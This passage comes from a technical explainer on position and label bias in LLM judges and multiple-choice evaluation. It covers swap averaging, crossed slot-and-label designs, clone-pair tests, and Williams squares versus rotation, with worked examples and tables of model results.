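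Cai and colleagues prove that averaging the two probabilities never changes which answer is ahead, but that any position bias shrinks the preference towards 50%. They also prove that the averaged probabilities generally don't fit a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose X leads Y by 1 and Y leads Z by 1, again with a bias of 1.1. The averaged probabilities imply a lead of 0.77 in each comparison. Under a Bradley-Terry model these leads would add up, putting X ahead of Z by 1.53, but comparing X and Z directly gives 1.61. The mismatch is small here, and Cai and colleagues note that a Bradley-Terry model may still be a good approximation.

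The shrinkage has more serious consequences. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that for answers of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies the apparent gap by about

$$1 - D^2$$

where *D* is the share of wins for the first slot minus the share for the second when the answers are equally good. A bias of 1.1 gives shares of 75% and 25%, so *D* is 0.5 and the gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.3. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time keeps only 36% of its gap. This matters because some ranking methods estimate each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality, and give less weight to insensitive judges. They can mistake a biased judge for one that can't tell good answers from bad.

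Liu and colleagues tested the formula by fitting the biases on one set of prompts and re-estimating 15 judges' sensitivities on another. The observed shrinkage closely followed the prediction, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. For Llama 4 Scout, the sensitivity estimated by swapping and averaging was 54% of the estimate obtained with an order term. Across four datasets, adding the term lowered the prediction error (log loss) on new comparisons by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, it also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, which matches the ranking from human votes.

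Uneven exposure to the two slots may explain the change at the top. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) found that claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first in the MT-Bench data, while llama-13b appeared first far more often than second. After also adjusting for length and for judges favouring their own family, they estimated the position bias at −0.165, which favours the second slot. The reported 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the upper limit looks like a misprint for −0.076, which would make the interval symmetrical and exclude zero.

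Estimating the order term, *b*, doesn't require showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, once each. Adding the log-odds for the first answer in each comparison cancels all three scores and leaves 3*b*. Cai and colleagues give the general rule that the comparisons must link all the answers, and at least one closed loop must leave some of the bias uncancelled. An evaluation that compares every model only with a fixed baseline that always appears first has no loops and can't identify the bias. This approach needs fewer calls than swapping every pair but, unlike a full swap, relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that preferences, measured in log-odds, add up across pairs.

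Estimating a bias that isn't there can also reduce accuracy. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a simulation with an unbiased judge in which a model with bias terms recovered 79% of the top answers, compared with 86% for the ordinary model.

### What BayesJudge proves and estimates

*BayesJudge* combines human and AI verdicts in one statistical model and proves two results about what can be learned from the data. One, the swap algebra, is that when the bias is constant, asking in one order identifies only the sum of the bias and the gap between the answers, and asking in both orders identifies each separately.

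If the judge has to choose a winner, an evaluator can't tell from the data how often it considered the answers equal. Suppose A wins 60% of forced choices. The judge might have a real preference every time, split 60 to 40. Or it might see a tie half the time, prefer A 30% of the time and B 20%, and split its forced choices on ties 60 to 40 as well. No number of forced choices would distinguish these cases. In a simulation that randomly turned ties into wins, the model's estimate of the tie probability was still 0.1 too low after 1,000 comparisons. Swapping the answers doesn't solve this problem, so an evaluator who wants to know about ties has to offer them as an option.

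*BayesJudge* also estimates the bias of three judges on pairs of summaries from SummEval. Its parameter β is half of *b* as defined above, so the table gives both.

| Judge | β | *b* | First slot's share of wins between equal answers, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1% |

The plausible range for DeepSeek-V4-Flash includes zero. The earlier counts of verdicts favouring each slot allow a rough check of the model's estimates. For GPT-4o-mini, half the logarithm of 27/273 is −1.16, very close to the model's estimate. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts of 1 and 794 give −3.3 instead of −4.7, but a calculation that depends on a single pair is unreliable. The model's estimates are also approximate: in a simulation with a judge whose true β was 2.0, the estimate was 1.40. Errors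 of that size are too small to explain the differences between the three judges, but the exact values are less reliable.

### Three kinds of false preference

When two answers are equally good, the ideal judge calls a tie in both orders. Any other verdict is a false preference, and the swap shows what kind. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, divide the overall rate of false preferences, *F*, into three parts:

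$$F = C + S + \frac{T}{2}$$

*C* is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders, *S* the share on which the same slot wins in both orders, and *T* the share with a winner in one order and a tie in the other. *T* counts half because only one of the two verdicts is a false preference.

Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same items on a checklist. They gave the pairs to three small judges in both orders, at a temperature of zero.

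| Judge | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | One win, one tie | Two ties | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 26% |

Judged by *F* alone, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B are almost identical. The split shows that position decided 58 of Llama's 60 pairs, so averaging its two verdicts would remove nearly all of its false preferences. The same treatment would leave the 27 pairs on which Qwen2.5-14B chose the same answer twice. Those choices may not all be mistakes, since meeting the same checklist doesn't guarantee equal quality and no human readers confirmed that the answers were equally good. All three judges tied every time when the two answers were identical and contained text, so for ordinary answers the problem appeared only when the wording differed. (Llama-3.1-8B did pick a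 winner every time between two blank answers.)

Despite its strong position bias, Llama chose the better answer every time when that answer met five more requirements than the other, compared with 61% of the time when it met only one more. This fits a bias that adds a limited amount to the log-odds and so matters most for pairs of similar quality.

Encouraging ties can reduce a judge's false preferences, but it can also make the judge miss real differences. A stricter prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's rate of false preferences from 26% to zero. It also cut the judge's success on pairs that differed by one requirement from 94% to 50%, because the judge called many of them ties.

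### What one swap leaves unresolved

Asking again with the answers swapped gives two measurements for each pair, so it can determine at most two unknowns. When the labels stay with their slots, *b* is the sum of the slot effect and the label effect, and separating them requires a design that also moves the labels.

A reversed verdict on one pair could come from random variation, the judge's general position bias, or a bias specific to that pair. Random variation is common enough to matter. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges on each of 80 prompts, ten times in each order, with nothing else changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 76% or 82%, depending on the order.

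*The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends taking repeated votes to deal with random variation, and randomising the answers' positions to deal with order effects. Neither remedy replaces the other. In the worked example, a majority of five votes would raise A's chance of winning from 82% to 95% when it comes first, and lower it from 33% to 21% when it comes second. Voting would therefore increase disagreement between the orders from 61% of pairs to 77%, because it reduces random variation but doesn't remove the order effect.

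The SummEval results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggest that a judge's position bias can differ from pair to pair. The judge ran at a temperature of zero and had almost no bias on average, yet it chose whichever answer came first on 38 pairs and whichever came second on 68. A judge with a constant bias and no randomness would favor the same position on all of these pairs. But some randomness can remain at a temperature of zero, so only repeated calls in each order could show how many of these results come from a bias specific to the pair.

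Swapping the answers can't remove the effect of style. A longer or more confident answer keeps that style in the other slot, so any bonus the judge gives it becomes part of *g*. That could be why Qwen2.5-14B chose the same answer twice on 27 pairs whose answers met the same checklist, and swapping those pairs again would only repeat the preference.

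## How can the effect of position be separated from the effect of the label?

An ordinary swap changes each answer's position and label together, because the first answer is always called "A". Separating the two effects requires labeling the first answer "B" in some prompts. Pairs of identical answers provide a different check, because a preference between them can't come from their content.

### Crossing answer order with label order

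The essay on canals can come first or second and be labeled A or B, which makes four prompts. In the table below, each prompt's name gives the canal essay's slot number and label letter. The slot code is + when the canal essay comes first, and the label code is + when it is labeled A. The win rates are invented, but the top and bottom rows match the earlier swap example, which had a gap of 0.4 and a bias of 1.1.

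| Prompt | First slot | Second slot | Slot code | Label code | Canal essay wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | A: canal | B: railway | + | + | 81.8% | 1.5 |
| 1B | B: canal | A: railway | + | − | 71.1% | 0.9 |
| 2A | B: railway | A: canal | − | + | 47.5% | −0.1 |
| 2B | A: railway | B: canal | − | − | 33.2% | −0.7 |

Suppose the log-odds are the sum of a content gap *g*, a slot effect *s* and a label effect *l*, where *s* and *l* take the signs in the table. To find *s* or *l*, the analyst multiplies each of the four log-odds by its sign in that effect's column and averages the results. The content gap *g* is the average of the four log-odds without any sign changes.

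$$g = \frac{1.5 + 0.9 - 0.1 - 0.7}{4} = 0.4$$

$$s = \frac{1.5 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.7}{4} = 0.8$$

$$l = \frac{1.5 - 0.9 - 0.1 + 0.7}{4} = 0.3$$

Standing first adds 0.8 to an answer's log-odds, and being A adds 0.3. The ordinary swap would have reported only the total of 1.1.

The four measurements also let us estimate how much the judge's preference for the canal essay depends on the order of the labels. Multiplying the position and label codes gives + for 1A and 2B, where the labels run A, B, and − for 1B and 2A, where they run B, A. With these signs, the estimate is (1.5 − 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.7)/4 = 0, so the preference is equally strong in both layouts. If the unusual B, A layout cut the gap from 0.4 to 0.2, the estimate would be 0.1.

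The design estimates the label effect from the difference between the bias when the labels run A, B (1.1) and when they run B, A (0.5). Its one weakness is that if seeing B before A made the judge pay less attention to position, the result would look like a label preference. Labels with no customary order, such as two arbitrary symbols, reduce this risk because neither order looks wrong.

### What two of the four prompts can show

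An evaluator who runs only two of the prompts can measure one effect by itself, while the other two remain confounded.

| Prompts run | Measured by itself | Confounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 2B: swap the answers, leave the labels in place | Content: 0.4 | Slot plus label: 1.1 |
| 1A and 2A: swap the answers and their labels together | Slot: 0.8 | Content plus label: 0.7 |
| 1A and 1B: swap only the labels | Label: 0.3 | Content plus slot: 1.2 |
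| 1B and 2A: swap the answers, with labels running B, A | Content: 0.4 | Slot minus label: 0.5 |

The usual swap, in the top row, is sensible if you only want to know which essay the judge prefers, because it cancels the slot and label effects together. Separating them matters if you want to fix the judge or change the template. New labels might help if the judge favours the letter A, but not if it favours whatever it reads first. The two effects can also offset each other. A judge that favours the first slot by 0.8 and the label B by 0.8 shows no bias in an ordinary swap, but a bias of 1.6 when a template labels the first answer "B".

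Three prompts are enough to estimate the three effects if the effects are additive, and the fourth tests whether they are. Running all four takes twice as many prompts as an ordinary swap, so an evaluator might run them on a sample of pairs and use the swap for the rest.

### More than two candidates

A Latin square can put each candidate in each slot equally often. To balance the labels too, the evaluator superimposes a second Latin square, made of labels, so that every candidate meets every label exactly once. The result is a Graeco-Latin square. For essays on canals, railways and steam, it needs three prompts:

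| | First slot | Second slot | Third slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A: canal | B: railway | C: steam |
| Prompt 2 | C: railway | A: steam | B: canal |
| Prompt 3 | B: steam | C: canal | A: railway |

Each essay appears once in each slot and once under each label, and each label appears once in each slot. This square takes fewer prompts than the 36 needed to cross all six essay orders with all six label orders. But each essay appears in only three of the nine combinations of slot and label, so the analyst has to assume that slot and label effects are additive. The analyst couldn't detect, for example, that the letter A helps only in the first slot.

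No Graeco-Latin square exists for two candidates. If two prompts put each essay and each label in both slots, each essay keeps the same label in both prompts, which is why the canal and railway essays needed four prompts. Graeco-Latin squares exist for every larger number of candidates except six. Leonhard Euler suspected in 1782 that there was none for six, and Gaston Tarry proved it around 1900 by working through the cases.

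Six candidates can still be balanced in 12 prompts. For each *i* from 0 to 5, the auditor starts with the candidates and labels in their usual orders and moves the front candidate to the back *i* times. The auditor runs the resulting order twice, once with the labels rotated 2*i* places in the same way and once with them rotated 2*i* + 1 places. Every candidate then appears twice in every slot and twice with every label, and every label appears twice in every slot. With two candidates and *i* running from 0 to 1, the same method gives the four prompts 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B.

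### Do models follow the slot or the label?

Much of the early evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where the model picks a correct answer instead of judging two essays. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and concluded that label preference was a main cause of the models' bias. For each label, they calculated how often a model picked the correct answer when that answer had the label. They took the standard deviation of these rates, which is near zero for an unbiased model.

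For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the labels, so that "B" could appear in any slot, only reduced it to 5.1. If the model had been choosing by slot, shuffling should have evened out the results across labels. Removing the labels reduced the standard deviation to 1.0, and the researchers attributed this remainder to position.

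Neither change isolated the effect of the labels. Shuffling the labels made the prompt less natural, and accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. Removing them also changed how GPT-3.5 Turbo answered, because it had to write out the full text of its choice. Some other models, including LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, still showed a pronounced bias without labels. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated a shuffling test and found it inconclusive because the change in bias varied widely between models. Replacing the letters with rare symbols didn't remove the bias.

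*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the crossed design. It compared a standard prompt with one that reversed only the labels, one that reversed only the answers, and one that reversed the answers together with their labels. With two options, these are the four prompts in the canal example. The table gives the share of choices that changed on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question.

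| Model | Only labels swapped | Answers and labels swapped together | Answers swapped, labels in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 89% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96% | 20% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Gemini Pro | 15% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 30% | 41% |

The 7B Llama model followed the slot almost every time, while the 13B model followed the label. The ordinary swap, in the last column, does not show this difference, so all three Llama models look equally biased. Across six tests, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to labels in 17 of 18 cases, all except PaLM 2 on Winogrande. That is hard to reconcile with a general rule that labels are the main problem. All these models are now old, but the table is a good reason not to assume that one model's bias has the same source as another's, even within a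 family.

An early test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also found that the effect of labels differs between AI judges. GPT-3.5 wrote two similar answers to each question, and three judges compared them in both orders. With the default names, "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases and the second in none. After the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first in 11% and the second in 29%. For GPT-4, renaming only reduced the share favouring the first answer from 30% to 29%. The names clearly affected Claude-v1's choices, while GPT-4's bias seems to have come mainly from position.

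Position also dominated when *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) had models pick the correct option from much longer lists, with up to 640 options. With 160 options in a medical dataset, three open models made 46% to 81% of their picks from the first fifth of the list, although the correct options were spread evenly. The paper also reports that the preference for early options persisted when the numbering ran backwards, so a bias toward small numbers can't explain it.

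Some newer audits change the labels without crossing them with the slots. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) shows judges the same pair labelled A and B in one call and 1 and 2 in another, then counts how often the verdicts agree. Low agreement suggests that labels affect the verdict, though random variation can also lower it. High agreement is harder to interpret, because a judge that always picks the first slot would reach 100% agreement. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a factorial design to separate position from label.

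An evaluator can also correct for both biases without separating them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues proposed PriDe, which treats the probability that a model chooses a label as the product of a fixed preference for that label and the probability the model would give the attached answer without that preference. PriDe estimates the preference by rotating the answers on a small sample of questions, such as 5%, then divides it out of the model's probabilities on the remaining questions. In the standard layout, the preference includes the effect of position. The correction depends on the preference staying fixed, and it doesn't always work. When Wang and colleagues tried PriDe on rating scales, it didn't reduce the number of classifications that changed when the scale was reversed.

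### Clone pairs

A clone pair is two identical answers shown as if they were different candidates. Their content gap is exactly zero, so human readers don't need to confirm that they are equally good. Swapping the two answers leaves the prompt unchanged, but swapping their labels changes it.

If the judge must pick a winner, two prompts are therefore enough to separate the effect of the slot from the effect of the label. The log-odds that the first slot wins are *s* + *l* when the labels run A, B and *s* − *l* when they run B, A. With the earlier values of *s* = 0.8 and *l* = 0.3, the first slot would win 75% and 62% of the time. But a forced choice between identical answers is an odd task, and a judge might fall back on a habit, such as naming the first answer, that has less influence when the answers differ.

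If the judge may call a tie, it should always do so when the two answers are identical. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that their judges always did, even though the same judges showed strong order effects on similar answers. Usami and colleagues call any other verdict on identical answers "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in the dark. Dark current is a narrower category than the false preferences discussed earlier, which were between differently worded answers.

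An audit should count pairs of blank answers separately from identical answers with text. In the study of three small judges described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B tied on identical answers with text but always picked a winner between blank ones. Usami and colleagues made 40 calls with text, 40 with empty answers and 40 with answers containing only spaces. Pooling all 120 calls gives a false-preference rate of 67%, although every false preference came from blank input, which many systems would reject before it reached the judge. The 80 blank calls also provide little independent evidence, because each kind of blank repeated a single prompt.

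### The 102-item study

Usami and colleagues then ran a larger test of whether judges that declare a tie between identical answers can also choose well between different ones. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, with 17 from each of its six categories. For each question, they showed the judges the benchmark's preferred answer beside an exact copy of itself. They also showed it beside a rejected answer of similar length, in both orders.

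The judges were Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, both run at temperature zero with a neutral instruction and a strict one. Under the neutral instruction, the judge was to select the better answer, or a tie if the two were substantially equivalent. Under the strict instruction, it was to pick a winner only if the advantage was large enough to matter in use. None of the four combinations of judge and instruction produced a false preference in its 102 clone pairs.

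Zero failures don't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the judge picks a winner between clones with probability *p*, independently on each pair, the chance of seeing no failures in 102 pairs is $(1-p)^{102}$. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{102} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/102} \approx 0.029$$

A judge with a true failure rate above 2.9% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 102 pairs. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives almost the same bound whenever there are no failures. By the exact formula, 59 pairs without a failure are enough to put the bound below 5%, but a bound below 1% takes 299. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and equally likely to fail, which nobody has shown for these questions. The bound applies to each of the four cells separately, not to all four at once.

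The two judges did less well when the answers differed. Each row below covers 204 comparisons, and accuracy counts a tie as a failure.

| Judge and instruction | False preferences on clones | Preferred answer chosen | Tie | Rejected answer chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 168 | 1 | 35 | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 120 | 67 | 16 | 58.8% |
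| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 178 | 3 | 23 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 162 | 14 | 28 | 79.4% |

Usami and colleagues required the lower confidence bound on accuracy to reach 75%. Both judges passed with the neutral instruction and failed with the strict one, although Qwen3.6-35B missed by only half a percentage point. How much Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell with the strict instruction also depended on the order of the answers. One of its verdicts with that instruction was invalid.

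Testing a judge on identical answers can't show whether it recognises quality, since a program that always returned a tie would get a perfect score on the clone test. The strict instruction made Qwen2.5-32B behave more like that program, returning 67 ties instead of one. Someone who could send ties to a human might still prefer the strict version, because when it named a winner it was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% for the neutral version. But the strict instruction gave Qwen3.6-35B both more ties and more wrong choices.

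The same questions produced the opposite result for another judge, gpt-oss-120b. Under the neutral instruction, it chose the preferred answer 89% of the time but picked a winner on two of the 102 clone pairs. Its observed failure rate was 2%, but the upper bound on that rate was 6.0%, above the researchers' 5% limit. Both verdicts were "A", which was also the first slot, so it is unclear whether the judge favoured the position or the letter. Two cases would be too few to tell anyway.

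Good average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy in particular categories. In a further test on 485 questions, Qwen3.5-35B had no false preferences on clones and chose the preferred answer 80% of the time under the strict instruction. In the category for following precise instructions, it chose the preferred answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%).

Besides exact copies, Usami and colleagues used pairs of short programs that were written differently but gave the same output on every permitted input. A computer had checked all the inputs, so the equivalence didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Three judges called all 96 pairs ties, in both orders and under both instructions, and also met the accuracy requirement when one program was faulty. The programs came from eight simple templates, so this success may not carry over to ordinary prose.

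Passing the clone test doesn't rule out order effects either, as the judges tested by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, used identical answers as a control to distinguish a general position bias from an order effect that depends on one answer carrying citations. But a position bias may affect the verdict only when the judge finds a difference between the answers, so this control can miss it.

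## Which orders should be run when there are more than two candidates?

Two candidates have only two orders, so swapping them covers every order. K candidates have K! orders, which means 6 for three candidates, 24 for four and 720 for six. An evaluator can sometimes run all 24 orders of four candidates, but rarely all 720 orders of six. Evaluators usually compromise by running K orders and averaging the results to estimate the average over all K! orders. The accuracy of this estimate depends on which K orders they pick.

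The default choice is rotation, which moves the front candidate to the back each time. Four candidates give the orders 0123, 1230, 2301 and 3012, so each candidate appears in each slot once. However, Yuan and Yuan (2026) prove in *Rotation Is Not Enough* that rotation leaves one family of order effects fully intact. They also show that a Williams square removes this family with the same number of orders if the number of candidates is even.

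### Four kinds of balance

A set of orders can be balanced in four ways:

| Balance | Condition |
|---|---|
| Slot | Each candidate occupies each slot equally often |
| Precedence | Of any two candidates, each comes before the other in half the orders |
| Reversal | For every order in the set, the set also contains the same order backwards |
| Adjacency | Every two candidates stand next to each other equally often |

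Reversal balance guarantees precedence balance, because each of two candidates comes first once in an order and its reverse. The opposite doesn't hold.

The next table compares five ways of choosing K orders when K is even. Reversal pairs are K/2 random orders and their reverses. The fourth design takes every second rotation and adds the reverses. For four candidates, this gives 0123, 2301, 3210 and 1032.

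| Design | Slot | Precedence | Reversal | Adjacency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | No | No | No | No |
| Reversal pairs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rotation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Every second rotation, plus reverses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Williams square | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Slot balance cancels any fixed bonus that a judge gives to a slot. Reversal pairs don't always cancel it. If a judge favours the first and last slots over the middle ones, a candidate at one end of the list moves to the other end when the order is reversed and keeps its advantage. Rotation cancels that bonus but leaves precedence uneven. In the four rotations above, candidate 0 comes before candidate 1 three times but before candidate 3 only once.

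### Building a Williams square

For four candidates, the first row is the seed 0, 1, 3, 2. Each new row adds 1 to every number in the row above, with 3 going back to 0 (addition modulo 4).

| | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Fourth slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Order 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Order 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Order 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each candidate appears once in each slot. The adjacent pairs, read from left to right, are 01, 13 and 32 in the first order; 12, 20 and 03 in the second; 23, 31 and 10 in the third; and 30, 02 and 21 in the fourth. Four candidates can form 12 ordered pairs, and each occurs once. In the four rotations, the adjacent pairs 01, 12, 23 and 30 occur three times each and the other eight never occur.

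The construction works because the steps between neighbours in the seed are all different: 0 to 1 is +1, 1 to 3 is +2, and 3 to 2 is +3 modulo 4. Adding the same number to a whole row leaves its steps unchanged, so across the four rows each step occurs once from every candidate. The third order is the first reversed and the fourth is the second reversed, so a Williams square for four candidates consists of two reversal pairs, chosen to balance slots and neighbours as well.

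For any even K, the standard seed is 0, 1, K−1, 2, K−2 and so on. Yuan and Yuan also tested another set of seeds with the same four kinds of balance.

| K | Standard Williams seed | Alternative seed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 1 5 2 4 3 | 0 2 1 4 5 3 |
| 8 | 0 1 7 2 6 3 5 4 | 0 1 3 6 2 7 5 4 |
| 10 | 0 1 9 2 8 3 7 4 6 5 | 0 1 3 7 4 9 2 8 6 5 |

For each item, the evaluator should randomly assign the numbers 0 to K − 1 to the candidates. No square of K orders cancels every order effect, but random numbering keeps the remaining effects from consistently favouring the same candidate. Williams squares also suit a judge that scores items in sequence, but here the judge sees all the candidates in one prompt and picks one winner.

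### Precedence cycles

Suppose candidate A does better when it comes before B, B does better when it comes before C, and C does better when it comes before A. No candidate gains from being early in general, so there is no slot bias. The preferences form a loop, which Yuan and Yuan call a precedence cycle.

If A gains from preceding B, B from preceding C, and C from preceding A, no order can give all three candidates this advantage. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB each give it to two candidates, while CBA, BAC and ACB each give it to one. The orders in each group are rotations of each other, so rotating an order never changes how many candidates have the advantage.

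The same happens when other candidates come in between. The table tracks the order of candidates 0, 1 and 2 in the two designs for K = 4, ignoring candidate 3. "Forwards" means the three appear in the order 0, 1, 2 or one of its rotations (1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1).

| Rotation | Order of 0, 1, 2 | Direction | Williams square | Order of 0, 1, 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0123 | 0 1 2 | Forwards | 0132 | 0 1 2 | Forwards |
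| 1230 | 1 2 0 | Forwards | 1203 | 1 2 0 | Forwards |
| 2301 | 2 0 1 | Forwards | 2310 | 2 1 0 | Backwards |
| 3012 | 0 1 2 | Forwards | 3021 | 0 2 1 | Backwards |

Suppose the judge gives candidate 0 a 40% chance of winning whenever these three run forwards and 20% whenever they run backwards. Half of the 24 orders run each way, so the average over all 24 is 30%. An evaluator who rotates from 0123 gets 40% in all four orders, while one who rotates from 3210 gets 20% in all four. Both conclude from their consistent results that order has no effect, yet their estimates are 20 percentage points apart. The Williams square gives 40%, 40%, 20% and 20%, which shows the effect and averages to the correct 30%.

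K candidates form K(K−1)/2 pairs, and each pair can have its own precedence effect. K−1 independent numbers describe each candidate's general advantage or disadvantage when it comes early. The remaining (K−1)(K−2)/2 describe independent precedence cycles, of which there are 3 for four candidates, 10 for six and 36 for ten.

### The blind spot

Let *f*(π) be the list of probabilities that the judge assigns to the candidates when they appear in the order π, recorded by candidate and not by slot or letter. Let μ be the average of *f* over all K! orders. The order variance *V* is the average squared distance between the two:

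$$V = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}\lVert f(\pi)-\mu\rVert^2$$

Rotation sorts the 24 orders of four candidates into six groups of four. Each group corresponds to one of the six ways to seat four people at a round table, since moving everyone over by one chair doesn't change who sits to whose left. Averaging over one group removes the differences within that group but leaves any differences between groups, which the design can't detect. A Williams square also sorts the 24 orders into six groups of four, but the groups are different, so it misses different order effects.

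Yuan and Yuan prove that the size of the blind spot depends only on the number of groups. With four candidates, the 24 orders can differ in 23 independent ways, and the six groups can differ in five. If order effects had no pattern, rotation and the Williams square would each leave 5/23 (21.7%) of the order variance in the average. Four orders drawn at random leave the same share, whatever the pattern. For six candidates, the share is 119/719 (16.6%).

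Much of the variance in real order effects comes from simple patterns, such as a bonus for appearing in a particular slot. For four candidates, three of the five dimensions of rotation's blind spot are precedence cycles. The Williams square's blind spot contains only patterns more complicated than the effects of slot, precedence or which candidates are neighbours.

The same reasoning limits what an audit can find. Let *S* be the spread of the results within the orders that a design runs, measured as their average squared distance from their own mean. Let *E* be the squared distance of that mean from μ. Averaged over random numberings of the candidates, the two always add up to the order variance:

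$$V = S + E$$

In the example above, the order variance for candidate 0 is 100 squared percentage points, since every result is 10 points from 30%. Rotation has a spread of 0 and an error of 100, while the Williams square has a spread of 100 and an error of 0. An audit that measures spread misses exactly the part of the variance that averaging over the same orders fails to remove, and running more items with the same rotations doesn't fix this.

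Reducing *E* brings the average closer to the judge's own average over all orders, which may still be wrong. Let *y* be the correct answer, written as 1 for the right candidate and 0 for the others. The expected squared error against *y*, known as the Brier score, splits into two parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \lVert\mu-y\rVert^2 + E$$

No choice of orders affects the first part, so averaging, like swapping, leaves a preference for long answers in place.

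Reversal pairs cancel any effect that changes sign when the list is reversed, including every precedence cycle. Averaging only reduces the part of the order effect that reversal doesn't change, leaving 33% of it with six candidates and 20% with ten. Rotation doesn't reduce precedence cycles, however many candidates there are. Which of the two works better depends on the model and the number of candidates.

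### Seven models on multiple-choice questions

Yuan and Yuan tested the designs on seven open-weight models. They used 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, and reduced each question to six options. They took the probabilities of the option letters as the answer, without letting the models reason first, and averaged them over six orders. The letters stayed with the slots, so any slot effect includes any label effect. The table gives the estimated share of the order variance that remained after averaging.

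| Model | Random orders | Reversal pairs | Rotation | Every second rotation, plus reverses | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.6% | 12.0% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.5% | 13.6% | 11.1% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 16.0% | 12.4% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 16.7% | 12.5% | 7.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
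| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.1% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 9.9% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Random orders left close to the predicted 16.6% on every model. The Williams square beat rotation on all seven models, but most of its advantage doesn't depend on balancing the neighbours. The design with every second rotation and the reverses closes most of the gap between the two, and the Williams square improves on that design by only about 10% on Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4, which Yuan and Yuan class as frontier models.

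The Williams square also made the answers more stable. Yuan and Yuan ran each design from four random numberings of the options. With rotation, the answer changed between two numberings on 14.2% of questions for Qwen3.8 and 28.1% for Llama. The Williams square cut these figures to 9.7% and 20.2%, and reduced the rate on every model by 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points. It also raised the share of questions that a model got right from all four numberings by 1.6 to 5.0 points.

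These improvements are large shares of a small quantity. On Qwen3.8 the order error fell by 61%, but in absolute terms it went from 0.0081 to 0.0032, while the total squared error against the correct answers was about 0.42. Where a small error matters is on close questions. If the leading option is ahead by a margin γ in the average over all orders, the chance that the design picks a different winner is at most

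$$\frac{2E}{\gamma^2}$$

For a question with a margin of 0.2 and an error equal to the Qwen3.8 average, the limit is 41% with rotation and 16% with the Williams square. The true chances may be much lower. With a margin of 0.6, both limits are below 5%.

Accuracy changed less than stability, and most of the gain came from averaging over several orders, not from how those orders were chosen. On 2,000 questions, Qwen3.8 scored 64.0% with one order, 68.3% with six random orders, 68.9% with rotation and 69.6% with the Williams square. PriDe, which corrects for label preference and needs only one call per question, improved on a single order for five of the seven models but did worse than every six-order design.

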